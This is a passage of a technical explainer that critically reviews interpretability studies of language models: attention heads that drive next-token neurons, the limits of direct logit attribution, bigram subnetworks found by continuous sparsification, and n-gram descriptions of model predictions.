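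The choice of formula matters more because, if one of the two terms is undefined, the other becomes the score. Under the printed formula, GPT-4 could answer "inactive" for all ten prompts and score 0.8, even with a useless description.

The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, while random guessing would give about 0.5. With 10 or 30 prompts per neuron instead of 20, the averages were 0.571 and 0.565. So the typical description was barely better than a guess, though some were much better. For example, GPT-4 sorted the test prompts correctly using the description that a head activates the neuron for "way" in "all the way".

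Neo and colleagues relied more on the shape of the distribution. Scores for next-token neurons had a skew of −0.13, meaning a longer tail on the low side, while scores for randomly chosen neurons in the same layers had a skew of +0.23. But skew doesn't show whether scores are above chance, and comparing the averages would be more direct.

GPT-4 also failed to explain one recognisable type of head, which, like induction heads, was active when the prompt repeated an earlier phrase. The prompts that activated these heads each repeated a different phrase, so they had no wording in common, and GPT-4 attributed the activity to longer or more complicated text.

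### Removing the heads

Neo and colleagues next set single heads to zero in the three GPT-2 models and measured the fall in the probability of the neuron's token. The fall was larger on prompts labelled active than on those labelled inactive. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers come from the same distribution, gave these p-values:

| Model | p-value |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.02 × 10⁻⁵ |
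| GPT-2 Medium | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.09 × 10⁻²³ |

The inactive prompts are a good control because they activate the same neuron. If zeroing a head merely disrupted the model, the token's probability should fall about as much on these prompts as on the active ones. However, Neo and colleagues report that the changes were small compared with the original probabilities.

The tiny p-values are compatible with this because they measure the evidence for a difference, not its size. The test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Either a gap of 0.5 with about 210 measurements in each group or a gap of 0.1 with about 5,300 would give roughly the p-value for GPT-2 Large. The p-values may shrink with model size partly because the researchers took more neurons from the largest model. The test also assumes independent measurements, but measurements that share a head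 or a neuron aren't independent.

Neo and colleagues offer two explanations for the small changes. Other heads may be active in the same contexts, or backup heads may take over when one is missing, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, observed in GPT-2 small. There are less favourable explanations too, such as a head that adds little to the neuron's input or a description that fits the wrong prompts. Further measurements could separate them:

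| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Similar heads share the work | In the intact model, several heads add comparable amounts to the neuron's input, and removing them together has a much larger effect |
| Backup heads take over | Later heads contribute more after the ablation, and holding them at their original outputs makes the fall larger |
| The head matters little | The neuron's activation barely falls, even with all other heads held at their original outputs |
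| The description is wrong | The token's probability falls on prompts that the description excludes |
| The token was almost certain | The margin falls clearly, but the probability doesn't |

The last case could be common, because the prompts are those that activate the neuron most. With one rival token, reducing the margin from 5 to 4 lowers the probability only from 0.993 to 0.982.

The paper is also ambiguous about where the labels came from. The main text refers to prompts on which the head "is described as active", which suggests GPT-4's descriptions, but the figure caption refers only to whether the head was active, which suggests the attribution scores. If the labels came from the scores, the ablation supports a link between the heads and the tokens but doesn't test the descriptions.

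In either case, ablating the head also removes the head's effects that bypass the neuron. To separate these, one could ablate the head while holding the neuron at its original activation. If the token's probability then stayed the same, the head's effect on it would have gone through the neuron.

### Why direct attribution can miss these heads

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses the logits of a one-layer transformer as a sum in which the attention output appears twice, once on its own and once inside the feed-forward layer's input. Direct logit attribution measures only the first of these contributions.

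For one head and one neuron, let a be the head's output, x the rest of the stream where the neuron reads it, k and v the neuron's key and value vectors, and u the unembedding vector of the token. Treat the normalisation scales as fixed and absorb them into k and u. The head's two effects on the logit are then

direct = u · a

through the neuron = [g(k · (x + a)) − g(k · x)] (u · v)

The direct effect depends on how well the head's output a matches u, and the other effect depends on how well a matches k. These vectors have 1,280 entries in GPT-2 Large, so a can easily match k while being perpendicular to u.

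Suppose g is ReLU, k · x is −1, k · a is 3, u · v is 0.8 and u · a is 0. With the head, the neuron's input is 2 and it adds 1.6 to the logit. Without the head, the input is −1, so the neuron is off and the logit is 1.6 lower. Direct attribution still assigns the whole 1.6 to the neuron and nothing to the head.

The "an" neuron is a partial exception. Miller and Neo found that its key vector also matches "an" fairly well, so the neuron partly amplifies a preference for "an" already present in the residual stream. A head that activates the neuron through this match would also make some direct contribution to the prediction of "an".

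Newer models also contain heads that affect the output without contributing to it directly. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied cases in which models write a plus instead of a minus, or the reverse, mid-calculation. In Gemma-3-27B, certain heads in layer 60 add nothing directly to the wrong sign's lead over the right one. But on 73 integration problems, zeroing one such head lowered that lead by 0.45 logits on average, and zeroing another raised it by 0.51. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that these heads act through later feed-forward layers. The effects were more than twice as large on an earlier set of problems, so their size is uncertain.

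Ranking by direct share can also overstate a head's importance. In Qwen-2.5-72B, the head with the largest direct share contributed 0.36 to the wrong sign's lead on determinant problems. Removing it lowered the average lead of 5.19 by only 0.17, and the preferred sign didn't change in any of the 147 cases.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) reports similar mismatches in Chinchilla, a large DeepMind model. On multiple-choice questions, the direct effects of 45 heads and feed-forward layers accounted for almost all the performance. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and another acted mostly through later heads. A component that works entirely through others would not have been among the 45.

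A ranking by direct attribution therefore mostly finds the components that write the token at the end. Repeating the attribution with a neuron's key vector, as Neo and colleagues did, finds heads one step further back, and ablation measures their total effect. Studies can also differ in what they count as "direct". In their path patching, Wang and colleagues count routes through feed-forward layers as direct and exclude only those through other heads, so a head that works through a neuron could rank near the top by their measure and have a direct logit attribution of zero.

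## The small subnetwork that makes bigram predictions

Most of the studies so far start with a component and ask which tokens it favours. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) instead started with a complete bigram table and searched the individual weights of eight GPT-2 and Pythia models for a small set that reproduces it. The largest model has about a billion parameters.

Chang and Bergen chose bigrams partly because a bigram table gives a prediction for every possible input. A circuit for subject-verb agreement has nothing to predict in most texts, and researchers often study such circuits inside the full model, where the circuits can depend on other parts. A subnetwork that predicts bigrams can run on any text with the rest of the model switched off. Chang and Bergen hope that researchers will add other circuits to it one at a time and see how the predictions change.

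### Learning which weights to keep

A subnetwork here is a copy of the model in which all but some of the weights are zero. A mask describes it with one entry per weight, 1 to keep the weight and 0 to drop it. In Pythia 1B the mask covers 805 million weights, so there are 2 to the power of 805 million possible masks, far too many to try one by one. The search method, continuous sparsification, lets the entries take values between 0 and 1 until the end:

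1. Freeze the model's weights, and give each weight w an adjustable number s, which starts at 0.
2. Replace w with w σ(βs), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). At the start every factor is 0.5.
3. Adjust the numbers s by gradient descent to lower the loss given below, and raise β by 0.1% at every step.
4. Stop when almost every factor is close to 0 or 1, and round.

As β grows, the factor on each weight moves toward 0 or 1, so the weight is effectively either removed or kept. With s = 0.02, the factor is 0.505 when β is 1 and 0.95 after 5,000 steps, when β is about 148.

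For a text whose current token is a, the loss is

Loss = −Σₜ P(t | a) log Q(t) + λ ‖M‖₁ / |M|

P(t | a) is the bigram probability of t after a, and Q(t) is the masked model's probability for t. The first term, the cross-entropy, is lowest when the two distributions are equal. In the second term, ‖M‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries and |M| is the number of entries, so the fraction is roughly the share of weights that the mask keeps. The constant λ sets how strongly the loss penalizes keeping weights. At λ = 100, keeping another 1% of the weights adds 1 to the second term, so the total loss falls only if the cross-entropy drops by more than 1.

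Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019) devised the method in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification* to shrink image classifiers, and trained the weights together with the mask. Chang and Bergen train only the mask, so every weight in their subnetworks keeps the value it had in the full model. They also leave the embeddings, the unembedding and the normalisation weights out of the mask, so these are always active.

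### About ten million weights

The comparison between a subnetwork and the bigram table uses surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a token's probability and another name for the loss on that token. In the restaurant corpus, "want" follows "I" with a probability of 0.33, so its surprisal is about 1.1. "To" follows "want" with a probability of 0.66, so its surprisal is about 0.4. The subnetwork and the bigram table each give a surprisal for every token in a stretch of text, and r is the correlation between the two lists.

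For all eight models, the search found a subnetwork with r above 0.95. The correlation stopped improving at roughly 10 million weights, whatever the size of the model, and much smaller subnetworks came close. For most of their analyses, Chang and Bergen took the sparsest subnetwork whose correlation was within 0.04 of the one they got without a size penalty. Four of the models gave these results:

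| Model | r, full model | r, best subnetwork of any size | r, sparse subnetwork | Weights in the sparse subnetwork | Share of non-embedding parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 7.2 million | 8.5% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 1.4 million | 0.17% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 | 0.952 | 0.9 million | 1.1% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 | 0.946 | 0.7 million | 0.10% |

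The full models correlate much less with the bigram table, as one would expect of models that use more than one token of context.

The weight counts understate the size of the subnetworks. Pythia 1B has 1.01 billion parameters, and the mask covers 805 million of them. The subnetwork's 1.4 million weights are therefore used with about 200 million others, nearly all in the embedding and unembedding matrices. These matrices already hold a lot of information about which tokens resemble each other.

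A high correlation also doesn't show that the surprisals themselves match. If a subnetwork's surprisals were all twice those of the bigram table, r would still be 1. But the search minimised cross-entropy, which would penalise such a mismatch, and Chang and Bergen report that comparing cross-entropies gives similar patterns.

### The first layer

In every model examined, the first feed-forward layer holds the largest share of the subnetwork. In the final version of Pythia 1B, feed-forward layers hold 82.1% of the subnetwork's weights and attention layers hold 17.9% (11.6% in the value and output matrices and 6.3% in the query and key matrices). That makes sense, since a bigram prediction doesn't require looking back at earlier tokens.

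In Elhage and colleagues' smallest model, the direct path from embedding to unembedding serves as a bigram table. Chang and Bergen tested whether that path is enough in Pythia models by dropping every weight in the mask. The correlation fell to 0.628 in Pythia 1B and to 0.305 in Pythia 160M, so in these models the direct path is a poor bigram table without the layers.

They then looked at what the first layer does to the residual stream. They recorded the stream after each layer at 128,000 tokens and fitted two matrices to it by regression. One converts the stream back into the embedding of the current token, and the other converts it into the final stream, just before the unembedding. A matrix can stretch a vector, rotate it, or both, and they wanted to measure only the rotation. Each matrix has a set of complex eigenvalues a + bi, and the angle of an eigenvalue measures rotation. A matrix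 that doubles every vector has the eigenvalue 2, with an angle of 0 degrees. One that rotates a plane by a quarter circle has the eigenvalues i and −i, which correspond to 90 degrees. They summarized each matrix by the median angle of its eigenvalues.

In GPT-2 large, the median rotation needed to reach the output falls from 70.5 degrees before the first layer to 46.3 degrees after it, so the first of 36 layers accounts for about a third of the initial rotation. The rotation needed to return to the input rises from 0 to 56.2 degrees. These changes fit Oskin's finding that the bottom layers of a GPT-2-style model remove the current token from the directions that represent tokens.

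The subnetworks reproduce the jump. In the Pythia 160M subnetwork, the rotation to the output falls from 68.5 to 34.5 degrees at the first layer. The Pythia 1B subnetwork shows a weaker effect. Random subnetworks with the same number of weights in each part of the model show a much smaller effect in every case. The angles don't measure how accurately the fitted matrices convert one vector into the other, so they only roughly indicate how far the residual stream has moved towards a prediction.

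### Removing the subnetwork

The full model might not use a subnetwork that can produce bigrams on its own. To test this, Chang and Bergen switched off the subnetwork's weights in the full model and measured the loss on 1.2 million tokens of new text. The loss rose drastically, but it hardly changed when they instead switched off the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same parts of the model.

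In sample texts, GPT-2 large without 0.1% of its non-embedding parameters continued "This is a sentence that" with only line breaks, while the version with the random removal wrote a sensible passage about the right to be forgotten. The bigram subnetwork alone produced text like "the best way to be the best to the same time", in which each word plausibly follows the one before.

The random control shows that removing just any 0.1% of the weights doesn't have this effect, but the random weights weren't matched to the chosen ones in magnitude. The search may well favour large weights, because a few of them can have as much effect as many small ones, and removing the largest weights in the first layer might badly damage the model whatever their function. Chang has released the mask for that model as a file of ones and zeros in *bigram-subnetworks-pythia-160m*, so a control with weights of matching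 magnitude would be easy to run.

Removing the subnetwork also damages much more than bigram predictions. Chang and Bergen conclude that the subnetwork is sufficient for bigram predictions and necessary for "reasonable next token predictions" of any kind. By their own ideal definition, a model without its bigram circuit should still do everything except predict bigrams. GPT-2 large can't make reasonable predictions of any kind without the subnetwork, so the experiment doesn't isolate a bigram function. If the first layer converts tokens into a form that all later layers use, removing that conversion would ruin every prediction, including those that depend on words far back in the text.

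### Overlap with pruned networks

Their other evidence that the weights matter comes from pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller. They trained a second mask for each model by the same method, but with the full model's predictions as the target instead of the bigram table. When they forced these "optimal" subnetworks to be very small, the subnetworks' predictions were closer to the bigram table than to the full model's predictions. Predicting bigrams is apparently an efficient way to approximate a language model when it can keep only a few weights.

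The two kinds of subnetwork share many weights. In Pythia 1B, the pruned subnetwork has only 0.93% of the non-embedding parameters but contains 38.0% of the bigram subnetwork. This overlap is 15.3 times what would be expected by chance, given how each subnetwork is spread over the parts of the model. This ratio can't be compared directly between models because its maximum differs. If the pruned subnetwork contained the whole bigram subnetwork, the ratio would be about 40 in Pythia 1B and about 6 in Pythia 160M, where it is actually 3.8. In GPT-2 small, the overlap is 7.3 times chance but covers only 14.3% of the bigram subnetwork.

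Removing the pruned network from the full model does about as much damage as removing the bigram subnetwork, and sometimes less, even though the pruned network is larger. The overlap between the two is weaker evidence. Both masks come from the same search method, and the very small pruned networks behave much like bigram tables, so it is not too surprising that two searches for nearly the same function in the same model find some of the same weights.

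### Subnetworks in untrained models

The most serious doubt is that the search may build a bigram mechanism rather than find one, because choosing which weights to keep is a form of training. Suppose a neuron has four random input weights, 0.7, −0.4, 0.2 and −0.9, and must have weights that add up to 0.5 to do the task. Keeping only the first three achieves this, even though the original weights were not trained for the task. With hundreds of millions of weights to choose from, a mask can create a great deal this way.

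The same doubt has come up about other circuits found by pruning. A LessWrong post, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, cites earlier work in which similar masks made networks with random weights perform well on vision tasks.

Chang and Bergen tested this themselves by running the search on models whose layers had never been trained. They used no size penalty here, so that each search could reach the highest correlation possible:

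| What the subnetwork could use | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1B | GPT-2 small (retrained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained model | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Random weights everywhere | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| Random layers, trained embeddings and unembedding | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |

With trained embeddings and a trained unembedding, random layers yield bigram subnetworks as good as those from trained layers in both Pythia models, and nearly as good in GPT-2 small. The high correlations alone are therefore not evidence that training stored bigrams in the layers. The subnetwork's location is also doubtful evidence of what training did, because the first feed-forward layer holds the largest share of the subnetwork even in a randomly initialised model. Chang and Bergen suggest that this may be because gradients are larger in early layers, which would affect both the search for a mask and the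 original training.

The table doesn't show how small a subnetwork of random layers can be, and Chang and Bergen don't report this elsewhere. Without a size penalty, most subnetworks keep about half of the weights, because nothing pushes the search to drop the useless ones. The claim about Pythia 1B, however, concerns a subnetwork with only 0.17% of the weights. If random layers with trained embeddings needed 50 times as many weights for the same correlation, that would be good evidence that training had already gathered the bigrams in a few places. If 0.17% were enough there too, the small size of the Pythia 1B subnetwork would be very weak evidence of this.

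They acknowledge that continuous sparsification might be too strong a probe, but point to their other experiments: the subnetworks reproduce the first-layer rotation, they share weights with pruned networks, and the full model's performance collapses without them. The rotation is the least convincing evidence. Any subnetwork that maps current tokens to next tokens has to make a similar rotation somewhere, while the random subnetworks used for comparison don't predict bigrams. A better control would be a bigram subnetwork taken from random layers, and given where such subnetworks are located, it might well rotate the stream in the first layer too.

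The collapse is stronger evidence, because removing a mechanism that the search had built from unimportant weights would have left the model intact. The full model therefore depends on these weights, though possibly for some reason other than bigrams.

Chang and Bergen don't claim that the subnetwork is the only one of its kind, and other weights in the same model may also be able to produce bigrams. Nor do they claim that the full model makes a bigram prediction in its early layers and then corrects it. They point out that the available tools can't show whether it does. The logit lens may miss a bigram prediction in the early layers, while the tuned lens, which fits a linear map from each layer to the output, can produce one that the model itself didn't make. In Pythia 1B, a linear map applied directly to the embeddings reached a correlation of 0.936 with the bigram table, so the tuned lens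 can yield a bigram prediction before any layer has run.

### After the model has moved past bigrams

Models resemble bigram tables most closely early in training and then diverge from them. Chang and Bergen repeated the search on saved versions of three models to see how the subnetworks changed. In Pythia 1B, the subnetworks matched bigrams best at about step 4,000 of 143,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did. The model apparently kept getting better at bigram predictions for a while after its output had started to diverge from them. Similarly, the jet bigram scores of OLMo-7B kept changing late in training.

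After that, the subnetworks became less compact. Based on a curve fitted to the results, 500,000 weights could reach an estimated correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at the end of training. The subnetworks also spread to more layers and included more attention weights. Chang and Bergen suggest that training partly reuses the bigram weights for finer predictions, which makes the bigrams harder to extract cleanly. The high correlations late in training raise the same doubt as before, because a good search could rebuild a bigram table from almost any layers. The loss of compactness is more informative because the search method stayed the same while the model changed.

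### N-gram rules for whole models

Another approach is to compare a model's predictions directly with n-gram tables, without examining its weights. Nguyen (2024) did this in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* for models whose exact training data he had, mainly a 160-million-parameter transformer trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

Nguyen's rules are more flexible than ordinary n-grams. They can keep each of the last few tokens, drop it or replace it with a wildcard. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule counts what follows that exact phrase in the training data. Another drops "tired" and counts what follows "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard and counts what follows "the", any one token, then "dog". Nguyen counts 378 distinct rules for contexts of up to seven tokens. For each prediction, he picked the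 rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's, then checked whether the rule and the model had the same top token.

| Rules available | Same top token, TinyStories | Same top token, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Current token only | 30.0% | 24.3% |
| Longest phrase found in the training data, up to 7 tokens | 56.7% | 43.9% |
| Best of the ordinary n-grams, up to 7 tokens | 65.6% | 52.8% |
| Best of all the rules, up to 7 tokens | 78.0% | 65.0% |

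The Wikipedia column comes from a model with 1.4 billion parameters. With another measure of closeness, the figures in the last row rise to 79% and 68%, the values Nguyen gives in his summary.

These last figures are easy to overrate, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the model's prediction. With hundreds of candidate rules, at least one will often match the model's top token. The second row uses one rule fixed in advance, and the match there is more than 20 points lower in both columns. Nguyen calls the rules a description of the predictions, not an explanation, because the method gives no way to know beforehand which rule will fit.

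The first row, which is the most relevant to the bigram subnetworks, shows that a table using only the current token matches the model's top prediction less than a third of the time, even on children's stories. If the trained model uses a bigram mechanism, something else in the model changes the top prediction in most cases.

### From single words to longer phrases

Nguyen also found that during training, his models' predictions first moved closer to the short rules and later away from them, while continuing to approach the rules that use six or seven tokens. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen found a similar order in more than 1,400 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They computed the correlation between the log-probability a model gives to a word and the word's log-probability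 in n-gram tables for n from 1 to 5. The correlation peaked first for single-word frequency, then for bigrams, then for trigrams, and so on. The order was the same in transformers and in two other kinds of network, Mamba and RWKV, though the researchers tested those two only below 170 million parameters.

They then predicted each model's log-probabilities from three quantities at once:

log P(word) ≈ b₀ + b₁ (log frequency) + b₂ (log 5-gram probability) + b₃ (similarity in meaning to the context)

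The coefficient b₁ rises steeply at first, then falls while b₂ rises, and finally both level off. The paper's main result is that three simple quantities explain up to 98% of the variance in the models' predictions, but this peak comes early in training, when the models rely mostly on word frequency and still predict poorly. In the largest models, the share later falls considerably but stays above 50%. Larger models also move further away from the short n-grams than smaller ones do.

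Even late in training, the models give common words more probability than you would expect from the 5-gram table. Michaelov and colleagues connect this with the bigram subnetworks that persist through training, but the evidence for this link is indirect because their regression includes single words and 5-grams but not bigrams. One could test the link more directly by shrinking the subnetwork's weights by a few per cent in a fully trained model, which should do much less damage than removing them. One could then check whether the predictions move away from the bigram table in particular or just get worse everywhere.
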